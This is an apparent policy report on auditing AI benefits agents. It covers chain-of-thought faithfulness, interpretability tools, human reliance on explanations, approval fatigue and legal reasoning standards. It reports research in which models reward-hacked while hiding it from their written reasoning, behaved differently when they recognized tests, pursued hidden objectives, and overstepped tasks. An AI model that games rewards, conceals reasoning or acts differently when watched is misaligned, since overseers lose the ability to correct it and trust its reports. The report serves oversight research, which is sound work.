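They also repeated the hint test on 100 moral dilemmas, using hints that contradicted a strong consensus among readers. The model agreed with the hinted answer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step dropped from 58% to 15%. In most responses with a hint, the answer was settled before the reasoning began, and no step affected it, including any that mentioned the hint. A response could therefore pass the ordinary hint test even though its reasoning had no effect on the answer.

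The evidence comes from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and mostly from math problems. An advantage of zero doesn't mean that a step was useless. If a model always works out a subtotal correctly, writing it down doesn't change the probability of any answer, but the answer may still depend on it. The measure identifies the step at which the outcome was settled. For run 4417, that is close to what a tribunal would want to know. The office could find that step by rerunning the agent from each logged step, but it should not expect an official to find it by reading the log. Rerunning takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long, since 300 steps with 50 continuations each make 15,000 partial runs.

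### Google's accidental penalty

Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates why with a training run in which the company did so by accident. The run penalized reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. The penalty also applied to written reasoning that mentioned such hacks, and Google measured the result.

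Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

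If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Most of the drop in hacking words would then come from the model writing less about its hacks, including those it still mentioned.

In a similar Google run with the model's thoughts hidden from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in the other run. This was a small run, separate from any production model, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The effect was in the same direction as in OpenAI's 2025 research, in which a model penalized for its reasoning kept cheating but stopped writing about it, according to Naru News.

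A buyer should therefore ask the provider whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the model's written reasoning, and whether the provider checked for accidents like this one. If training did reward or penalize the reasoning, then reasoning that shows no misconduct is weak evidence that the model behaves well.

### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are less favorable. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the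 model's misbehavior than that of earlier models.

One suspected reason is a design change. Press reports claimed that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word. This would let it do more reasoning without writing it down. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes experts' fears of opaque reasoning and a commitment from OpenAI's chief scientist to keep the written reasoning interpretable.

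OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make reasoning less informative. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved as models got better at predicting text and with some changes in architecture. The ability to control what the reasoning contains, such as by leaving out a topic on request, could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can hide something may not hide it, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models scale.

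The second ability can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend from outside the companies. UK AISI, which tests leading models before release, found that many of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

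Training might reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that lacks the relevant information, reasoning that contains it but can't be followed, and clear reasoning that the monitor misjudges. It treats missing information as the most serious problem because a better monitor can't make up for it. Its training method improved both monitorability and faithfulness in several settings. It is still unknown whether the gains survive further training or hold up in a model trying to evade the monitor. I don't expect a benefits office to see this in a product soon.

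*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model with longer reasoning can match a larger model with short reasoning and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. Buyers can already choose the smaller model. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that more capable AI should not come at the expense of scrutability, and the extra cost seems worth it for a public office.

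### Probes

Researchers can examine what a model computes instead of reading what it writes. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers have several ways of interpreting these activations.

A probe is the simplest. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labeled, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

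$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the values the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for one concept.

A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. A model that reads a claim file will probably represent the claimant's nationality somewhere, even if nationality doesn't affect its decision. To check, researchers remove the direction $w$ from the activations and let the model continue. If the model then refuses foreign claimants less often, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model was using something that lies along $w$.

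Training a probe takes labeled examples and little computing power, and running it adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In a 2025 study by the evaluation group Apollo Research, probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary chats. If 10 of an office's 10,000 daily agent runs were deceptive, a probe with that false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms even if it caught all 10, so more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. A probe also covers only the concept that someone chose to look for, so it doesn't explain any fixed share of the model's behavior.

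### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody specified in advance. It is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, most of which are zero for any given token, and then reconstructs the original from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimizes $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The output is a list such as "resignation from a job: strong; legal exclusion: strong; foreign surname: weak". The labels are guesses, and a feature labeled "foreign surname" may also respond to unusual spelling.

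Engineers can test whether a feature inside a model affects its output by changing the feature and seeing what the model does. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then claimed to be the bridge. To test whether a foreign surname influenced a refusal, an engineer would set the "foreign surname" feature to zero and see whether the decision changed.

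The reconstruction always loses some information. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The lost information could include whatever decided a case. Building a full set of autoencoders also takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind used more than 20% of the computing power that had trained GPT-3 to build Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that simple probes had beaten autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave autoencoders lower priority. A probe is probably the better choice for a concept that the office can already name.

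### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one particular token. In Anthropic's 2025 method, researchers first train a replacement, built from readable features, for parts of the model. They run the prompt through it, calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the output, and delete the weak links. They then simplify the resulting diagram by hand.

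For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this path in the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features, which changed the answer to Sacramento. This result is stronger evidence than a probe's score because the graph correctly predicted a specific change.

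Anthropic used the same method to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original model for about half of a varied set of prompts, and the researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing even a short prompt takes hours, and a claim file with its rules may have 20,000 words, so the method is impractical for a whole run. An investigator could use a graph on one decisive token, such as "refuse", after using the log to narrow the search.

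### Activations in words

The newest methods translate activations into ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholders where the software inserts the activations, and a question. An investigator could insert the activations from the moment of the refusal and ask, "Which facts about the claimant matter here?"

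A natural language autoencoder needs no question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes its two parts. One model turns the activations $h$ into a text $z$, another turns $z$ back into activations, and the two train together to make the result match:

$$\min \; \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z = V(h)$$

If the reconstruction is good, the text as a whole carries information about the activations, but individual sentences in it may still be false. Tests on three Claude models found that the descriptions were readable and informative but contained verifiably false claims about the text the model had read. Further training did not make these claims less frequent, possibly because it penalizes a false detail only slightly if the second model can rebuild the activations without it.

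Oracles have similar weaknesses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activations contain from what an oracle can put into words, and studies concepts that fine-tuned oracles miss. If an oracle reports "no sign of nationality", the activations may therefore still contain that information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle's stated confidence does not reflect the uncertainty in the activations. As a partial remedy, it mentions asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree.

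An oracle can also base its answer on the question alone. A simple control is to ask about nationality again with activations from a file that doesn't mention it. If the answer stays the same, the oracle wasn't using the activations.

A trained oracle uses about as much compute to answer a question as a chatbot uses to reply, and much less than an attribution graph requires. But its answer is another explanation that may be plausible and false, so it has to pass the same kind of test as the agent's own reasoning. Neither reconstruction quality nor the share of correct answers measures how much of the model's behavior the oracle's explanations account for.

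### How laboratories use these methods

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only prompt the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result shows the value of access more than that of any one method.

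Anthropic also used internals in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025. The researchers found features related to recognizing artificial scenarios and suppressed them during safety tests. Misbehavior became more frequent in some of the tests, so the ordinary results had been somewhat too favorable. The researchers could not have measured this by reading transcripts, and it is the best example so far of using a model's internals to answer a question that a buyer should care about.

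Not every developer relies on such checks. *Astra is hard to monitor* criticizes OpenAI for having no promising substitute if written reasoning stops being informative, although the company is investing in other methods.

### What a deployer can run

All the internal methods need the model's activations, but a customer who rents a closed model receives only text. Several large providers also withhold the full written reasoning and show a summary, which a different model may have written. A hint test on that summary doesn't test the full reasoning. The office can still use hint tests and repeated runs to check the agent's decisions and letters.

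An office that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use all the methods described above if it can hire people who know how. A competent engineer can build a probe. For the other methods, the office would probably depend on published tools, which exist for only some open models.

The provider can recover a run's activations almost exactly by feeding the logged text back through the same version of the model, even if a fresh run would have produced a different letter. It therefore doesn't need to store activations for every run. For a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, they would take up about 1.3 megabytes per token, or roughly 130 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. Recovery works only if the logged text is complete, including the raw reasoning. If the provider hides the raw reasoning from the office, the contract should require the provider to keep it for as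 long as the office keeps its own log, and to give it to an independent examiner when a court or regulator asks.

### What each method could support before a forum

Investigators use a lead to decide where to look. Corroboration makes a conclusion more likely when other evidence already supports it. Proof, as used here, would justify a finding without further evidence from inside the model.

| Method | Output | Who can run it | What it could support |
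|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model's stated reasons | The deployer, if the provider supplies the full text | A lead; corroboration if it mentions an improper reason |
| Hint test | How often the reasoning mentions a known influence | The deployer | Proof that the reasoning omits that influence in some cases |
| Repeated runs with one fact changed | The difference in decisions | The deployer, while the version exists | Proof that the fact affects this version's decisions |
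| Probe | A score for one concept | Whoever holds the weights | A lead; corroboration if removing the concept changes the decision |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | Whoever holds the weights and a trained autoencoder | A lead; corroboration after a successful intervention |
| Attribution graph | A diagram of the path to one token | The provider or a specialist laboratory | Corroboration for that token, if interventions confirm it |
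| Oracle or natural language autoencoder | A description in words | Whoever holds the weights and the trained translator | A lead |

An admission in an agent's written reasoning deserves more weight than a denial or silence. If the reasoning includes "the claimant is foreign, so I should be stricter", the office has to investigate, even though the sentence may have had no effect on the decision. If the reasoning never mentions nationality, the office has learned very little about whether nationality affected the decision.

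In the claimant's case, an investigator might start with an oracle that describes the model as attending to her nationality. A tribunal should not accept that description on its own, so the investigator would next run her file 200 times with her real nationality and 200 times with the local one. If the agent refused 150 times in the first group and 90 in the second, the difference would be far beyond chance and would show that nationality affects how this version treats her file. It wouldn't show that she would have been paid on the day, since the agent refused 90 times even with the local nationality. The tribunal would have to decide whether the difference is enough to overturn the refusal of her claim, and no examination of the model's internals can decide that.

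## Testing whether explanations help the people who rely on them

An explanation can be faithful and still not help its reader. In run 4417, the agent accurately reported which payroll record it had used, but its explanation did not alert the official that the record belonged to somebody else. The office therefore also has to test how well officials catch mistakes when they have the explanation.

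### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, separates measures of reliance from measures of trust. A questionnaire can measure whether officials trust an agent, but researchers have to examine the officials' decisions to find out whether they rely on it appropriately.

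Suppose an official reviews 100 drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. He signs 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so his under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5%, and his over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%. The office then adds an explanation to each draft, and he signs 79 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. He now handles 85% of the drafts correctly instead of 84%, but he catches 6 errors instead of 8. When most drafts are right, almost anything that makes people sign more often will improve their overall accuracy. The office should therefore report the two error rates separately.

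If people make their own decision before they see the advice, researchers can also measure who changes their mind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two ratios for this:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times the person switched to right advice}}{\text{times the person was wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times the person kept a right answer}}{\text{times the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

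RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. If an official switches to the agent's answer in 7 of the 10 cases where he was wrong and the agent was right, his RAIR is 70%. If he keeps his own answer in only 3 of the 8 cases where he was right and the agent was wrong, his RSR is 37.5%. Officials have to decide before seeing the agent's answer, which takes time and may make them more careful. The ratios therefore describe officials who work this way, not those who start from the agent's draft.

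### Explanations of single answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Working with the system improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found an exception in experiments where people solved mazes with an AI's help. It argues that if an explanation takes as long to check as the maze takes to solve, the easiest thing to do is accept the AI's answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than doing the task. By that standard, the official would get little help from three paragraphs of reasoning about Rule 12, but he could compare the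 two dates of birth in seconds if they were shown side by side.

Later experiments tested the kinds of explanation that language models produce. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most participants, with 25 people in each group. In both experiments, half the answers were wrong.

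| Task | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Factual questions | Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Factual questions | Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Exam problems | The model's full written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
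| Exam problems | A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Exam problems | An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

On the factual questions, links to sources were the only addition that clearly reduced over-reliance, and adding an explanation to the links undid most of that benefit. (People accepted wrong answers so often because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.) The links were real and mostly relevant, which isn't true of every AI product, but 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked ended up right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click, though people who click may be more careful anyway.

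Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation happened to contradict itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. An office shouldn't ask its agent to smooth over contradictions in a draft, because they are among the few warnings that readers notice.

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer help. Their figures are less clear. People who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, and their overall accuracy was 60%, the same as for people who saw arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Showing arguments on both sides is promising but needs a bigger trial.

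Participants in the same experiment rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time and the model's own reasoning only 57% of the time. They also accepted wrong answers most often when shown the one-sided argument. A vendor's survey showing that customers find its explanations helpful is therefore no evidence that those customers catch more mistakes.

People are also poor at finding faults in written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier work in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognize right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

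Statements of uncertainty have done little better. In the studies summarized in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording led people to accept fewer answers, but they were no more accurate. Confidence scores steered people toward the higher-scoring recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were equally confident, and reported relying on the system to about the same extent, whether they received an explanation of its uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. A warning such as "Payroll returned two people with this name" gives an official a reason to check a particular fact, which a general warning that a draft may contain errors does not, but these studies did not test warnings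 that specific.

### Reviewing a long run

Someone reviewing an agent's run may have to find one bad step among a hundred. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of those six people noticed.

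The researchers then tried shorter presentations of finished runs. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, though the two formats were tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process had looked reasonable. The aquarium run would probably have looked reasonable too, since looking up prices and multiplying them is the right method.

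In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full log. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the log alone, a difference too small to mean anything with 12 people. When people correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6), possibly because the checklist was based on the agent's own account and could show a green tick beside a requirement that the agent had not met.

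In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect in the agent's code that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

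They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but an official who has forty seconds for a draft can't do this kind of checking. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the two. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

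The log often already contains evidence against a wrong result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of the failed runs it examined contained information that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In run 4417, showing the mismatched dates of birth at the top of the official's screen would probably have helped him more than a better account of the agent's reasoning.

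### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this effect. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

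Fatigue is only part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they were fresh. They worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

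Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans probably need changing more often than routine commands, but the difference also suggests people pay more attention to a decision they can understand as a whole.

Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to help people stop an agent from overstepping its task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They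 received about 11 requests instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the seven.

The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some extra participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. People in every group reported feeling in control.

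The wording of a request for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead without individual approval, often because the user had turned the requests off. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request should read "Close Anna Kovács's claim and send her a refusal" rather than "update_status(88-203, 4)", which an official can't judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether an action can be undone.

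*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a model, not from observations of people. Attackers could exploit this fatigue, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

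People can approve fewer of an agent's actions without overseeing it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent stop approving each step but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This kind of oversight works only if users can see what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

### Lawyers, judges and operators

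Most of this evidence comes from laypeople, programmers and technology employees. Professionals may behave differently, because they know the subject and are responsible for the result. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found little sign that judges follow the scores blindly. The first randomized trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect from providing the scores. These findings suggest that not everyone defers to a machine, but a risk score is far less persuasive than a well-written draft judgment.

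*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyzes the New York court system's rules and guidelines on AI, which call for lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and for evidence, such as error rates, that does not exist. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed law students about how thoroughly they check AI output. Students who had repeatedly encountered invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. These ratings are self-reported, and the difference may arise simply because careful students find more invented citations.

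Grid operators have had few such systems to test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described AI decision support in grid control rooms as still at an early stage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that scientists who review an agent's result may adopt the agent's framing instead of testing it, but this is an inference from research on other kinds of advice.

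### Design rules and how well the evidence supports them

| Rule | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an explanation by the errors people catch, not by their confidence or satisfaction | People were confident in wrong results in two studies of agents, and felt in control in a third while approving excessive actions | Strong |
| Put the source beside each factual statement, already open | Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68%, but most people never clicked | Moderate for links; opening them automatically is untested |
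| Put whatever could prove the agent wrong at the top | People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw contradictions, and most failed runs contained contrary evidence | Moderate for the principle, weak for any particular display |
| Let separate software tick the checklist, not the agent | A checklist based on the agent's own account raised confidence in wrong answers | Weak: one study of 12 people, which did not test the alternative |
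| Ask for approval of plans and irreversible actions, not of every step | Refusals of a dangerous command fell from 17% to 5% over a long session | Strong that long sessions reduce attention, weak that fewer requests restore it |
| Describe the effect of an action and whether it can be undone | User reports and interviews | Weak: no controlled comparison |

### A test that an office can run

Because most of these rules have only moderate or weak support, an office should test its own screen with its own officials before it relies on them. It can do so as follows:

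1. Take closed cases on which experienced staff agree about the right decision.
2. Plant one known error in some of them, of a kind the agent really makes, such as the wrong person's record, an outdated rule or a missing letter from a doctor. Then let the agent finish the draft and write its own explanation. If a tester wrote the explanation, it might give the error away.
3. Assign officials at random to review the drafts with or without the explanation. Keep everything else the same, including the time allowed.
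4. Count the errors caught, the right drafts sent back by mistake (false alarms) and the minutes spent. An error counts as caught only if the official identifies it, because he might send a draft back for some unrelated reason.

An office could give a third group links that open the wrong passages, as a placebo. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) similarly compared valid citations with citations picked at random from other people's questions. If officials sign just as readily with the wrong links, the presence of links is reassuring them and they aren't reading the linked passages.

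The number of decisions needed depends on the improvement the office wants to detect. Suppose officials catch 50% of the errors without the explanation, and the office would adopt it if the rate rose to 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the test's power). The number of drafts with errors needed in each group is approximately

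$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.2275)}{0.15^2} \approx 166$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 170. Detecting a rise from 50% to only 55% would take about 1,560 people per group. A study with 12 people, like those of the web agent, could reliably detect only a very large effect.

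The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but they aren't if each official makes several, because some officials catch more errors than others. If each official reviews $m$ drafts with errors and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's decisions are, the office has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 10 such drafts each and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs 323 decisions from 33 officials instead of 170 from 17. A smaller office can have every official review half the files with the explanation and half without, in varied order, and compare each official's results with and without it.

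The planted errors should also vary, because an office that planted the same mistake 170 times would learn only about that mistake. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task.

A higher catch rate still has to be worth the staff time it takes. Suppose 2% of 10,000 real drafts are wrong. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 65% would stop 30 more wrong drafts. If false alarms also rise from 3% to 5% of the right drafts, officials will send back 196 more right drafts, which takes 49 hours at 15 minutes each. Reading the explanations takes another 167 hours at one minute per draft. The office would need about seven hours of work for each additional error it caught, which seems reasonable if that error would have left someone without an income.

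Officials may be more suspicious in a test where one draft in five is wrong than in ordinary work, where one in fifty is. At the real error rate, each group would have to review about 8,500 drafts to encounter 170 errors. The office can instead plant a few errors in the daily workload after launch, tell staff about the practice but not the timing, and have the mailing software hold back any signed letter that contains a planted error.

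## Setting the standard for legal reasoning

Suppose Anna Kovács appeals against the refusal in run 4417, in which the benefits agent opened another person's payroll record. Her lawyer uses an agent to draft the argument, and the judge uses another to draft the ruling. All three agents produce legal reasons, but the benefits office, the lawyer and the judge owe different kinds of reasons, so their agents need different standards.

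### Why a correct outcome is not enough

In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must state their grounds clearly enough for a party to use a right of appeal. A judge who decided appeals by tossing a coin would be right about half the time, but the losing party could never show where the judge had gone wrong. The grounds must also cite law that exists and connect it to the facts. "Rule 12 excludes people who resign without good cause" may state the law accurately, but it doesn't justify a refusal unless the office adds that Anna Kovács resigned and explains why her cause was not a good one.

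Public authorities must also give the reasons they actually relied on. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency itself gave, so the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because that reason appeared contrived.

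An advocate has no such duty. She may argue a point she privately doubts, and the court only has to decide whether the point is right. It therefore hardly matters whether her agent's explanations are faithful, as long as the argument is sound and honest.

| What the agent drafts | Who answers for it | To whom | Possible consequence | Must the reasons be the real ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer's argument | The lawyer who signs it | The court, the client and the bar | A fine, discipline or a negligence claim | No |
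| A court's ruling | The judge | The parties, through a higher court | Reversal | Yes, but higher courts normally take the written reasons at face value |
| A public authority's decision | The authority, and the official who signs | The person affected and the reviewing court | The court sets the decision aside | Yes, and a court can reject a pretext |

The weakest check in the table is the one on judges. Judges are generally immune from claims for damages, and their deliberations are confidential, so nobody outside a judge's chambers will normally see what the agent proposed or how much of it the judge changed. In October 2025, two US federal judges disclosed that their staff had used AI to draft orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors. The parties noticed those errors because they were visible in the text, but they could not have noticed if a draft had used real cases and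 correct quotations to push a judge toward one side.

### Right verdicts on the wrong facts

A model can reach the right verdict partly because of facts that should not count. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. Asked what Andy was guilty of, both specialist legal models given this case answered correctly (assault, or intentional injury under Chinese law).

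The researchers took ten phrases from each case and hid them in every possible combination, which makes 1,024 versions. They recorded how strongly the model favored the verdict in each version, and calculated what each combination of phrases contributed. For two phrases $a$ and $b$, the joint effect is

$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v$ is the model's score for the verdict when only the phrases in brackets are visible, so $I_{ab}$ is what the pair adds beyond what each phrase contributes alone. The researchers also calculated effects that appear when any one of several phrases is present.

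Sixteen legal experts and volunteers labeled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. For example, phrases about Bob's actions were forbidden in a judgment about Andy. A joint effect counted as reliable if it involved at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Reliable effects made up only 41.5% of the total effect strength in one model and 44.5% in the other. Across four models and five collections of cases, with 100 cases from each collection, more than half of the effects were unreliable.

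That figure probably overstates the problem. Chen and colleagues rely on a theorem that their formula reproduces the model's score on every masked version. But a formula with that many adjustable weights can reproduce any set of 1,024 scores, so the match doesn't show that the model reasons this way. The measure also adds up effects even when they cancel each other out. In Andy's case, "with a shovel" raised one model's score for assault by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Both count as unreliable, although together they barely changed the result.

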